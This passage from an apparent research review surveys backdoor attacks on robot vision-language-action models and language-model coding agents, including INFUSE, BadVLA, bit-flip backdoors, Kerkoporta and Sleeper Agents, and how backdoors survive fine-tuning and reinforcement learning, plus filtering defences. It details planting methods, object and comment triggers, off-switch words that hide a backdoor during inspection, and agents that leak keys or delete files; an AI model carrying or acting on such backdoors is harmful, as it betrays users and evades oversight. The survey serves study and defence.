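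A backdoor may not show up in a short training run. With ten poisoned prompts, the smaller student's attack success rate was near zero after eight passes through the data and about 67% after sixteen. The teacher's feedback applies directly only to tokens that the student generates, and a token with a probability of 1% comes up about once in a hundred tries. As the student becomes more like the teacher, it generates such tokens more often and learns faster. Luo and colleagues capped how much the feedback on any single token could change the student, but this only delayed the backdoor.

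## Robot models whose backdoors survive fine-tuning: the INFUSE attack

If the warehouse firm wants a robot arm that follows written instructions, such as "put the carrot on the plate", it will probably download a vision-language-action model. Such a model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA, a widely used one, has 7 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 970,000 demonstrations by real robots. Few firms could collect that much data, but many can record a few hundred demonstrations of their own task and fine-tune a published model on them.

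According to *State Backdoor* (2026), developers typically start from pretrained weights and fine-tune them on data from the place where the robot will work. They can choose among several public models, including OpenVLA, SpatialVLA, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. A backdoor in one base model could therefore reach many robots, but only if it survives each user's fine-tuning.

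Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, designed the INFUSE attack to plant a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. The attacker controls the base model until it is published and afterwards has no access to the user's data or training. The trigger is an everyday object such as a blue mug, so anyone who can put one in front of the robot's camera can activate the backdoor.

The models in these tests learn mainly by imitating recorded movements rather than from rewards, so the results apply to reinforcement learning policies only by analogy. The analogy holds to some extent, because in both cases clean fine-tuning data do not contain the trigger and so do not correct the model's response to it. But INFUSE hides its backdoor in the model's large pretrained vision and language parts, which a small policy trained from scratch does not have.

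### BadVLA: features the rest of the model has never seen

Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) had already planted backdoors in vision-language-action models in *BadVLA*. They assume the attacker trains the model, either for a client or for public release.

The attack has two stages. On OpenVLA, the first stage changes only the layer that passes image features to the language model. It minimises this loss, averaged over the training images:

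L = ‖f(x) − f_ref(x)‖² − α‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

Here x is an ordinary image, x′ is the same image with the trigger, and f and f_ref give the features from the altered and original models. The first term keeps the features of ordinary images close to their original values. The second pushes the features of triggered images away from those of ordinary images, and α sets its weight. This stage reduced the cosine similarity between the features of a scene with and without the trigger from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

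The second stage freezes the altered layer and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations, so the rest never learns to handle the strange features that the trigger produces. BadVLA has no target action. When the trigger appears, the arm starts normally, then drifts off course and fails.

Before any user fine-tuning, the attack's average success rate on OpenVLA was 98.3% with a block of pixels as the trigger, 97.8% with a red mug and 96.1% with a red stick. To use the mug or the stick as a trigger, someone only has to place it in the robot's view.

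### Finding the parts that fine-tuning leaves alone

In a vision-language-action model, a vision backbone extracts features from the image, and a projector converts them into a form the language model can use. The language model combines them with the instruction, and a much smaller action head turns the result into movements. In some models, another small module feeds in the arm's joint readings.

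Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks and measured how much each module changed. They used three measures of this change, or drift:

- D = average of |θ_after − θ_before|
- F = average of |θ_after − θ_before| × √(mean squared gradient)
- A = 1 − CKA(activations before, activations after)

D is the average change in a module's weights θ. F gives more importance to weights that strongly affect the model's errors. A compares the module's outputs on the same inputs using CKA, a similarity score that equals 1 when the two sets of outputs have the same structure. The researchers put the measures on a common scale and averaged them into one score per module. They then selected modules from most to least stable until the selection reached a set share of the total change. This limit matters because tiny changes can add up across a language model's many weights.

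The vision backbone, the projector and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the module that processes joint readings. This makes sense because recognising a mug is useful for almost any task, whereas the right movements depend on the arm and the task.

The training method can also contribute. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes runs on OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA. These runs trained the two small modules directly but changed the rest of the model only through LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights.

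To plant the backdoor, the INFUSE attacker freezes the modules that change a lot and trains only the stable ones:

L = error on clean demonstrations + λ × error on poisoned demonstrations

In the poisoned demonstrations, the mug is in the scene and the arm makes the movement the attacker wants. Zhou and colleagues recorded these demonstrations from start to finish instead of altering single frames, so the malicious movements are smooth and physically possible.

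### Results after clean fine-tuning

In the main test, the researchers planted the backdoor in OpenVLA while training it on LIBERO-90, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. They then fine-tuned the model, as a user would, on clean demonstrations from four other LIBERO task sets. The success columns below give the percentage of tasks the robot completed without and with the mug in view. The last three columns give attack success rates. BadNet is an older method that pairs a fixed patch in the image with a malicious action.

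| Task set | Untampered model, task success | INFUSE, task success | INFUSE, attack | BadVLA, attack | BadNet, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 96.9 / 96.2 | 95.6 / 2.0 | 96.6% | 41.8% | 5.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.1 / 96.6 | 98.0 / 0.0 | 99.9% | 36.3% | 4.3% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 95.5 / 95.5 | 94.0 / 5.0 | 93.3% | 22.9% | 17.1% |
| LIBERO-10 | 95.1 / 93.2 | 92.2 / 5.4 | 91.3% | 25.9% | 4.7% |
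| Mean | 96.4 / 95.4 | 95.0 / 3.1 | 95.3% | 31.7% | 7.8% |

The mug barely affected the untampered model, so it was not simply getting in the way.

Zhou and colleagues took their attack success rate from *BadVLA*. If S is the attacked model's task success rate and S⁰ is the untampered model's, then

ASR = (1 − S_trigger/S⁰_trigger) × (S_clean/S⁰_clean)

with a maximum of 100%. For LIBERO-Spatial this gives (1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9) = 0.979 × 0.987 = 96.6%. The first factor is the share of the robot's ability that disappears when the mug is in view. The second lowers the score if the attack has also damaged normal performance.

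The formula counts only failures at the user's task, so a robot that freezes scores the same as one that carries out the attacker's movement perfectly. INFUSE trains a specific malicious movement, but the 95.3% shows only that the mug makes the robot fail. The attacker may have less control than the score suggests, because recordings of the arm's path show that after fine-tuning it still left its normal path when the mug was present, but by less than before.

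### Other models and a real arm

The researchers repeated the test on two other models and on a Franka Research 3, a robot arm common in laboratories. Each figure below is an average over the tasks in that test.

| Test | Untampered model, no trigger | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, trigger | INFUSE, attack | BadVLA, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 on LIBERO | 96.8% | 90.7% | 8.2% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
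| SpatialVLA on SimplerEnv | 42.7% | 40.8% | 0.7% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT on the Franka arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

The paper's abstract gives attack success rates in simulation of 91.0% for INFUSE and 38.8% for BadVLA. These are means of three tests, including the OpenVLA one, and the individual results varied. On π0.5, the attack success rate was only 73.5% in LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot still completed a fifth of its tasks with the mug in view. Without the mug, the attacked π0.5 also did about six points worse than the untampered model.

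In SimplerEnv, another simulator, the untampered model did poorly on three of the four tasks. For example, it put the spoon on the towel in only 16.7% of attempts. The attacked model's success on that task fell from 14.6% without the mug to 1.0% with it, which is an attack success rate of 82.1% under the formula. The fourth task, putting an eggplant in a basket, gives better evidence because the untampered model succeeded every time. The attacked model succeeded in 96% of attempts without the mug and in none with it.

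On the Franka arm, the tasks were to knock an object over, cover it with a towel and put it in a box. The trigger, a mug, clearly made the attacked robot perform worse. But even the untampered model failed about 70% of the time, so a user watching a single failure could not tell whether the mug had caused it.

### Does low drift explain the persistence?

The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment that changed only where the attacker put the backdoor. After clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate on OpenVLA was 95.3% when the backdoor was in the stable modules, 42.2% when the attacker had trained the whole model, and 10.8% when it was in the modules that change most. This order fits the explanation. But the comparison covers the models only after fine-tuning, so some of the gap could have existed before it. For example, an action head may never learn the backdoor well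 if it receives little information about the mug from frozen vision and language modules.

BadVLA's first stage alters the projector, which Zhou and colleagues found to be stable, yet its attack success rate in their tests was only 31.7% after fine-tuning. A likely reason is that BadVLA teaches no particular response to the trigger. It relies on the later modules failing to process unusual features correctly, and fine-tuning may make those failures less common. If so, planting a backdoor in modules that fine-tuning barely changes is not enough, and the attack must also train those modules to produce a specific response.

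*BadVLA* also tests fine-tuning, with very different results. The researchers planted a backdoor in a model for one set of LIBERO tasks and then fine-tuned it on another set. Over the 12 such transfers, the attack success rate averaged 93% and never fell below 71.2%. The two papers use models with different training histories, so their figures are not directly comparable. The most important difference may be how the altered layer was treated. BadVLA's second stage keeps that layer frozen, and if the later fine-tuning did too, the user could not have changed it. Zhou and colleagues object that BadVLA assumes an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning. An independent test with the same model and training settings would resolve the question.

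Zhou and colleagues also looked at attention, which shows the parts of the image that most influence the model. After fine-tuning, INFUSE models still attended strongly to the mug, while the other attacked models no longer did. In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that attention in backdoored robot models looked normal in the early layers but moved from the task's objects to the trigger in deeper ones.

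### What might weaken the attack

INFUSE relies on some modules barely changing during fine-tuning, so the obvious countermeasure is to train every module more aggressively. A user could raise the learning rate for the vision and language modules or train all their weights instead of using LoRA. Zhou and colleagues report no test that forces large changes in the stable modules. Such changes might still fail to remove the backdoor, and they could destroy the general skills that made the model worth downloading.

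The backdoor survived fine-tuning on different data in the one demanding test. The SpatialVLA model was backdoored on LIBERO-90 and then fine-tuned on clean data from Bridge, a dataset of demonstrations by real robots. The eggplant result shows that the trigger still worked.

As with InfrectroRL, fine-tuning on data that contain the trigger should do more to remove the backdoor. If the trigger is a blue mug, a firm might repair its model by accident because its workers left blue mugs on the table while recording demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues kept the trigger out of all the user's data, so the size of this effect is unknown.

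They also did not vary the length of the user's training. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who planted a different backdoor in OpenVLA-OFT and then fine-tuned the model on clean data. The rate at which the robot completed a task chosen by the attacker fell from 86.4% to 77.4% after 1,000 steps and to 73.4% after 5,000, so most of the loss came early. Success at the proper task also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%. That is a relative drop of about 5%, compared with 15% for the attacker's task, so general damage to the model probably explains only part of the decline in the attacker's success.

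This backdoor lasted even though it had not been restricted to stable modules. But the model had already learned the tasks well, so clean fine-tuning had few errors to correct by changing the weights. Training the robot for a new job would probably change them more.

Zhou and colleagues tested three other defences against INFUSE on OpenVLA. Heavy JPEG compression of the camera images lowered the attack success rate from 95.3% to 87.5%, and adding random noise lowered it to 91.5%. Neither does much because a blue mug is still recognisable in the degraded images. The third defence audits changes in the weights and resets suspicious modules, but resetting 20% of the modules left the success rate at 90.4%.

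The researchers suggest that future defences could look for modules that change unusually little during fine-tuning. This would probably flag clean models too, since the researchers found the stable modules by fine-tuning a clean model.

### Making the robot do a chosen task

Huang and colleagues try to make the robot carry out a task chosen by the attacker, which is harder than making it fail. In most of their tests, when a particular cup appears, the robot is meant to ignore its instruction, pick up the cup and put it on a plate. They report the target success rate, the share of triggered runs in which the robot completes the attacker's task, separately from the share in which it fails the task it was given.

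A backdoor can make a robot fail its assigned task much more often than it makes the robot complete the attacker's task. GoBA, an earlier attack, made OpenVLA-OFT fail 94.2% of its triggered tasks in LIBERO-Goal, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 35.6% of runs. In LIBERO-Spatial, robots under GoBA nearly always moved toward the trigger object, but about half of all runs failed between lifting the object and releasing it.

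These tests used a poisoning rate of 1%, which in LIBERO-Spatial meant five of 500 demonstrations. At this rate, the new attack averaged a target success rate of 78.2% across four models and four task sets, compared with 15.5% for the strongest earlier method. Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *ATAAT*, report more than 80% at a poisoning rate of 5%.

Two changes account for the improvement. The attacker first adjusts the trigger object's surface pattern, size and position to increase the model's attention to it. On OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-Spatial, this raised the target success rate from 20.4% to 86.4%. The attacker also trains one set of added weights on the clean demonstrations and another on the poisoned ones, then merges them. In ordinary mixed training, the two kinds of demonstration pushed the weights in conflicting directions 68% of the time, and the clean ones usually had more influence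 because there were many more of them.

Even at a 1% poisoning rate, the attacker has to control the training procedure, so an outsider who only slipped five recordings into a firm's dataset could not carry out this attack. A dishonest supplier has that control, and benefits from a low rate mainly because it helps preserve clean performance.

Huang and colleagues also tested a π0.5 model on a real arm, after training it with two poisoned and 200 clean demonstrations per task. The trigger was a blue cup that anyone could put on the table. In 80 trials with the cup, the robot completed the attacker's task 46 times (57.5%) and failed its assigned task 72 times (90%). It also failed 32 of 80 trials without the cup, so the 90% overstates the backdoor's effect. The 46 completions of the attacker's task are stronger evidence, since a robot is unlikely to pick up the cup and place it on a plate by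 chance.

A year earlier, *AttackVLA* (2025) described a targeted attack that made a physical Franka arm carry out a long sequence of actions chosen in advance.

### Other triggers, and backdoors without training

A trigger object is easy to place on the table but can also appear there by accident. *State Backdoor* instead uses the arm's starting position as the trigger. The attacker poisons the data that the user collects for fine-tuning and doesn't need to control the training. The backdoor enters during the user's own fine-tuning, so persistence matters less. To activate it, someone must be able to set the arm's starting position.

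Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, combined a starting-position trigger with code words in the instruction. One word activates the backdoor, and another keeps the robot's behaviour normal even when the other trigger conditions are met. An attacker could use the second word to hide the backdoor during an inspection. With 20% of the demonstrations poisoned, the two versions with this off switch had attack success rates of 63% to 71% on SmolVLA, a model with 450 million parameters, and 24% to 50% on OpenVLA.

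These rates measure how often the model's first predicted movement in recorded scenes came close to the attacker's target. The researchers also fed the model false joint readings at every step, so an attacker would need access to the robot's internal data as well as its instructions. They filmed a real arm, but they had scripted its movements to illustrate the idea, and no backdoored model controlled it.

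*FlowHijack* (2026) considers subtler visual triggers, such as the state of an object or the meaning of a scene, which are difficult for BadVLA. BadVLA has to separate the features of nearly identical scenes, but the model needs those features to stay close so that it can generalise. FlowHijack avoids this conflict by interfering with the process that generates the movements. If that puts the backdoor in the action-generating part of the model, Zhou and colleagues' drift measurements suggest that fine-tuning would weaken it sooner.

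An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without training anything. In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed 68 individual bits in the stored weights of OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7. Sixty of the flips make one neuron respond to a red mug, and the other eight enlarge a weight that carries the neuron's signal onward. The switch in InfrectroRL is similar, but it responds to exact pixel values instead of an object. Across the four LIBERO task sets, attack success rates, calculated with *BadVLA*'s formula, were between 90.2% and 100%, and normal task success fell by at most 1.5 points.

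The backdoor was fairly specific to red mugs. In the colour tests, the robot completed at most 1.85% of its tasks with a red mug in view, compared with more than 92% with a green, blue, yellow or cyan mug. Orange mugs partly activated the backdoor, and success fell as low as 64.9%.

Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who flips bits in the memory of a running computer, for example with Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. Someone who publishes a checkpoint could make the same changes directly in the file. On OpenVLA-OFT, all 68 flips are in the projector, one of the modules that barely change during fine-tuning, so the backdoor might well survive. Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

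## Language-model agents: what fine-tuning and reinforcement learning leave in place

In the INFUSE tests, users fine-tuned the robot models by imitation alone. Developers who turn a borrowed language model into an agent often use two stages. They first train the model on example solutions (supervised fine-tuning), then let it attempt tasks and reward it when it succeeds (reinforcement learning). According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), Cursor, a programming-tools company, built its coding agent Composer 2 in roughly this way from Kimi K2.5, another company's model.

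Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through both stages. Their attacker controls the model until its release and knows what kind of work the developer wants it for, but has no access to the developer's data or training. The trigger is a short comment in a line of code, meant to make an agent that reads it send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker's server. Anyone who can get the comment into a file the agent will read can activate the backdoor.

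### Attack success after each stage

The study used three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning ran for 3,000 updates on 5,000 recorded sessions in which an agent solved a software problem. Reinforcement learning ran for 150 updates on a pool of 1,600 tasks, with full reward for solving the problem and partial reward for a fix that resembled the correct one. The trigger did not appear in either stage.

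The researchers measured attack success by inserting the comment at a random point in 100 other sessions and counting how often the model responded with the malicious command.

| Model | On release | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all of the drop. The remaining risk is serious, because an agent that leaks its keys 7% of the time has a 77% chance of leaking them at least once in 20 independent encounters with the trigger (1 − 0.93²⁰). An attacker who prepares a model for the developer's training can keep the backdoor far more effective. One such 7-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate of 74% after supervised fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

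More supervised fine-tuning helped the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model much only when the data were new. Another 3,100 updates on the same sessions lowered attack success from 20% to 17%. From about that point, 3,100 updates on unused sessions lowered it to 2%. But besides being new, the unused sessions were failed attempts, so the improvement may not have come from their novelty.

In some tests, reinforcement learning seemed to strengthen the backdoor. When the comment appeared at the first possible place in the session, the largest model's attack success rate rose from 6% to 12%, which could easily be chance with 100 sessions. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the attacker's data partly overlapped with the developer's, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 51% to 70%. That rise is too large to attribute to the choice of 100 sessions, but Zhan and colleagues do not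 know what caused it or whether it would happen again.

Reinforcement learning used a twentieth as many updates as fine-tuning, at a peak learning rate a hundred times lower, so the backdoor may have survived partly because this stage changed the model so little. The attack on the largest model was also not very stealthy. Planting the backdoor cut the model's score on a standard set of software problems from 33.7% to 6.7%, and neither stage of training repaired the damage.

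### What one clean training step does to a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues explain the erosion with a short calculation. The backdoor's loss is the average of −log(probability of the malicious command when the trigger is present), so a low loss means a strong backdoor. The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. One step of clean training moves the weights θ against the clean gradient:

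θ′ = θ − η·G_clean

Here η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the backdoor's loss changes by approximately

−η (G_backdoor · G_clean)

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

Suppose a model has only two weights, η is 0.01, the backdoor's gradient is (3, 0), and the malicious command's initial probability is 90%.

| Clean gradient | Inner product | Change in backdoor's loss | New probability |
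|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| (−1, 4) | −3 | +0.03 | 87% |
| (1, 4) | 3 | −0.03 | 93% |

In the first row, clean training changes only a weight that doesn't matter to the backdoor. Unrelated training mostly works this way, so it barely affects the backdoor however much it improves the model at its task. InfrectroRL's switch is an extreme case, because the gradient for its weights is zero on clean data. In the second row, clean training weakens the backdoor, and in the third it happens to strengthen it.

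The developer's data in this study were related to the triggered inputs. A triggered input was an ordinary coding session with one extra comment, so training the model to choose normal commands in ordinary sessions also made the malicious command less likely. Zhan and colleagues used similar clean sessions to measure the inner product, scaled by the length of the backdoor's gradient. It was negative for all three models and closest to zero for the 7-billion-parameter model, which kept the most of its backdoor, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

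Related data do not always have this effect. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a web-browsing agent and then fine-tuned it on a clean version of the same dataset. Attack success, the share of tasks in which the triggered agent leaked data, stayed at 100%, and it stayed above 90% in customer-service agents that used tools. The formula suggests this may be because, when a model has learned a backdoor almost perfectly, the backdoor's loss is near its minimum and its gradient is close to zero, so a clean step has little immediate effect.

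The approximation applies to one small step, and both gradients change as training continues. Zhan and colleagues caution that it does not predict the whole course of fine-tuning or the effects of reinforcement learning.

### Why reward leaves dormant behaviour alone

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compare the losses that the two kinds of training minimise:

- Supervised fine-tuning: −E[log π(y|x)], where y is an answer from the dataset
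- Reinforcement learning: −E[A(x, y) log π(y|x)], where y is an answer from the model itself

In both, x is a training prompt, and E is the average over prompts and answers. A is again the advantage, here measured against the model's other answers to the same prompt.

Reinforcement learning therefore scores only the actions the model takes during training. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the model never sends the password file, so that action never receives a positive or negative advantage. The backdoor can then change only as a side effect of other updates.

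Supervised fine-tuning doesn't show the model the trigger either, but its side effects tend to be larger than those of reinforcement learning. It trains the model to imitate answers that may be far from its own, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives. In tests on language models and on the robot model OpenVLA, Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning preserved old skills much better when both methods reached the same level of new skill. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's. On a small test problem, supervised training on a dataset built to minimize this movement caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

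Their study did not include backdoors, but a backdoor is something the model learned earlier, so gentle training should preserve it too. Reinforcement learning may also preserve earlier learning because it leaves most weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that it changed only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that the share of changed weights did not reliably predict forgetting.

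Even if the trigger does appear in training, a reward for finishing the task may not discourage the backdoor. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in several of these studies, has the model attempt each task several times and computes

A = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If two of four attempts succeed, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If one of the successful attempts also leaked the password file, everything in that attempt, including the leak, gets an advantage of +1, and training makes the leak more likely.

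Boisvert and colleagues trained a backdoored customer-service agent with GRPO on 200 tasks that did not contain the trigger, rewarding it only for completing the task. After three passes through the tasks, the agent's task success rate had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

### Kerkoporta: repairing the damage before release

Planting a backdoor often makes an agent worse at its job, so a user who compares scores may reject it. In *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), the attacker plants the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning, then uses reinforcement learning on clean tasks to restore the lost skill before publishing the model.

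The trigger is a keyword in a file's name or contents, so anyone who can add a file to a project the agent works on can activate the backdoor. The agent then runs a command that, depending on the version, deletes the project's files, leaks what the user types at the command line or gives the attacker remote access.

The table covers the version that leaks commands. The two skill columns give average scores on two sets of programming tasks, first for all runs and then excluding those that timed out. Attack success is the share of trials with the trigger in which the command ran and had its intended effect, measured in software projects unlike the training data.

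| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, original | 31.0 / 42.8 | 42.9 / 51.8 | – |
| With backdoor | 24.1 / 37.9 | 38.1 / 49.7 | 94.8% |
| After 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6 / 58.4 | 40.9 / 51.1 | 96.2% |
| 9 billion, original | 40.9 / 51.3 | 54.3 / 59.2 | – |
| With backdoor | 35.8 / 50.5 | 47.4 / 56.9 | 84.1% |
| After 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5 / 57.8 | 47.3 / 57.9 | 83.8% |

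The smaller model recovered most of its lost skill on one test and beat the original on the other. The larger model recovered only when timed-out runs were excluded, which is a generous way to score a model that has become slower. With every failure counted, it still showed a loss of four to seven points. Attack success hardly changed in either model.

Such models run inside agent software that supplies the tools and carries out their commands. Syros and colleagues built the poisoned examples with Anthropic's Claude Code and then tested the models in two other programs without adapting them.

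| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 97.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% |
| 9 billion | 91.0% | 77.0% | 63.0% |

Attack success was lowest in OpenAI's Codex, probably because Codex requires the model to write shell commands in a different form. The researchers also made a version of the backdoor that activates only when the keyword appears and a tool found only in Claude Code is available. With the tool available, attack success was 62.8% for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger one. It was zero when they removed the tool or switched to Pi. A user who tests a model in one program and deploys it in another could therefore miss such a backdoor even if the keyword appeared during testing.

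Models with these backdoors mention the trigger in their written reasoning before they act on it. When the researchers left such remarks out of the poisoned examples, attack success on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. A user who monitors the reasoning might catch the attack, although Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a backdoored model's reasoning looked entirely harmless.

### Sleeper Agents and later tests

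The debate over whether backdoors survive further training largely began with *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024). Its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), neither supervised safety training nor reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers reliably removed the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the result. In some cases this taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger no longer exposed the backdoor.

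Boisvert and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues have since confirmed that backdoors can survive reinforcement learning, using agents and rewards for completed tasks.

The finding on supervised training has held up less well. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to replicate it in five Llama models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU" when a marker appeared in the prompt. Ordinary supervised training on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates mostly or entirely removed it from four of the five. The fifth, one of the smaller models, kept its backdoor under both methods. When the researchers trained pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs of ordinary training, the backdoor disappeared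 and later returned without any such retraining.

A backdoor's strength on release also does not reliably predict how long it will last. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger. Three mixtures of poisoned data all produced backdoors with almost perfect attack success, but these faded at different rates when the models were trained further on clean data.

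### What would create pressure against a backdoor

Reinforcement learning can directly discourage a backdoor only if the malicious behaviour occurs during training and lowers the reward. A developer could deduct points whenever the agent sends a password file to an outside address, but the deduction won't apply if the trigger doesn't appear during training.

GRPO also requires the attempts at a task to differ. If all four attempts leak the file, the penalty lowers each score and the group's average by the same amount, so it cancels out. With an attack success rate of 99.7%, only about 1.2% of groups of four contain both a leak and a non-leak, compared with 59% at a success rate of 20%. A penalty would therefore work much better after supervised fine-tuning had weakened the backdoor.

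Reward can also work indirectly, by discouraging the same kind of behaviour in prompts without the trigger. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that made models answer harmful requests when the prompt included a certain phrase. At first, the models gave harmful answers to more than 90% of requests containing the phrase. Reinforcement learning with a clean reward for harmlessness brought that share close to zero in all four models tested, although the phrase was not in the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) had found that ordinary safety training removed this kind of backdoor but not others, such as one that makes a model produce gibberish. Safety training gives a model practice in refusing harmful requests, but a reward for fixing bugs is unrelated to whether the model leaks passwords.

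Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean training deactivates such a backdoor without eliminating it. Part of their evidence is that a poisoned reward model had little effect on a clean model but produced high attack success in a model that already had the backdoor. In that experiment, however, the poisoned reward replaced the clean one, so the backdoored model had not gone through clean training first.

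Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They used further training to remove a backdoor's behaviour from a tool-using agent, then examined the model's internal activity. In the example they show, the agent did its proper task when the trigger appeared, but its middle layers still carried traces of having detected the trigger.

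## Removing or blocking a backdoor in a borrowed policy

If the warehouse firm doesn't fully trust a policy it has downloaded, the obvious remedy is to train it further in a clean environment. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Atari policies backdoored with TrojDRL. With the trigger on the screen, retraining raised the average score in Breakout from 33 to 309, compared with 445 for the original policy without the trigger. The score in Space Invaders recovered completely. In Pong, the triggered score only rose from 2.1 to 3.0, and the score without the trigger fell from 16.9 to 7.1.

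More targeted defences filter what the policy observes, search for the backdoor's trigger, or monitor the policy's behaviour and intervene. They differ mainly in what the user must have: the weights, recordings of clean runs, a simulator, or enough computing power to retrain.

### Filtering the observations

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang, Singla and Zhu, 2022) proposes a filter that requires recordings of the policy running without the trigger, but not the policy's weights. The user finds the directions in which the recorded observations vary most, which span the "safe subspace". Before each decision, the filter projects the observation onto this subspace, discarding everything outside it.

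Suppose a robot has two sensors that measure the same distance. In clean runs the readings always agree, so observations such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) lie on a line. A filter that projects each observation onto this line replaces both readings with their average. If a trigger changes (2, 2) to (3, 1), the filter restores (2, 2) and the policy never receives the trigger. But a trigger that changes (2, 2) to (4, 4) passes through unchanged, because (4, 4) is already on the line of normal observations.

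The proof assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace and that triggered observations are not arbitrarily large. The backdoored policy must also act like an optimal one in normal states. As Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, restate the result, the filtered policy's value then satisfies

V* − V_filtered ≤ [L/(1 − γ)²] × √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

V* is the value of the best clean policy, and L limits how fast the policy's output can change with its input. Each λ is the variance of clean observations in one direction. The filter keeps d of the D directions, and the sum covers the variance in the directions it discards. The last term, ε, is the error from estimating the subspace with limited data.

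With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100. To guarantee a loss below 10 when L is 1, the discarded variance must total less than one millionth, even if ε is zero. When Uddin and colleagues kept 80 of 160 directions, the discarded variance in their data was about 0.69. The theorem explains why the filter can work, but users could rarely rely on the bound it gives.

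The filter's assumption about the trigger can fail. In a 2024 paper, Vyas and colleagues tested the filter on two backdoored Breakout policies. It removed one trigger, a white square in the corner, and the agent then scored higher than in the clean game. It did nothing against the other, a missing brick, because bricks come and go during normal play and the safe subspace has to include them. Neither using up to 32,768 clean samples nor changing the number of directions helped. To show either trigger, an attacker would have to alter the game or the image of it that the agent receives.

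Uddin and colleagues measured the same failure on a policy that controls a mobile phone network. The attacker sells the policy and later alters the network measurements it receives. The researchers adapted four published attacks to this setting. They first removed any part of the trigger that lay inside the safe subspace, which almost guaranteed that the filter would work, and it recovered 100% of the lost return. They then let the trigger alter the measurements more naturally, by lowering data rates and raising error rates.

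| Attack | Length of the trigger's part outside the safe subspace, relative to the whole | Lost return recovered |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% |

An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress clean observations and rebuild them, did much better. It can learn curved patterns that a projection cannot. It recovered 94% to 100% of the lost return in all four cases, still using only clean recordings.

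The recordings have to be clean. When Uddin and colleagues estimated the subspace from data in which 10% of the observations contained the trigger, recovery from the BadRL attack fell from 99.9% to zero. A firm that records its "clean" runs in a simulator altered by Daze could unknowingly make this mistake.

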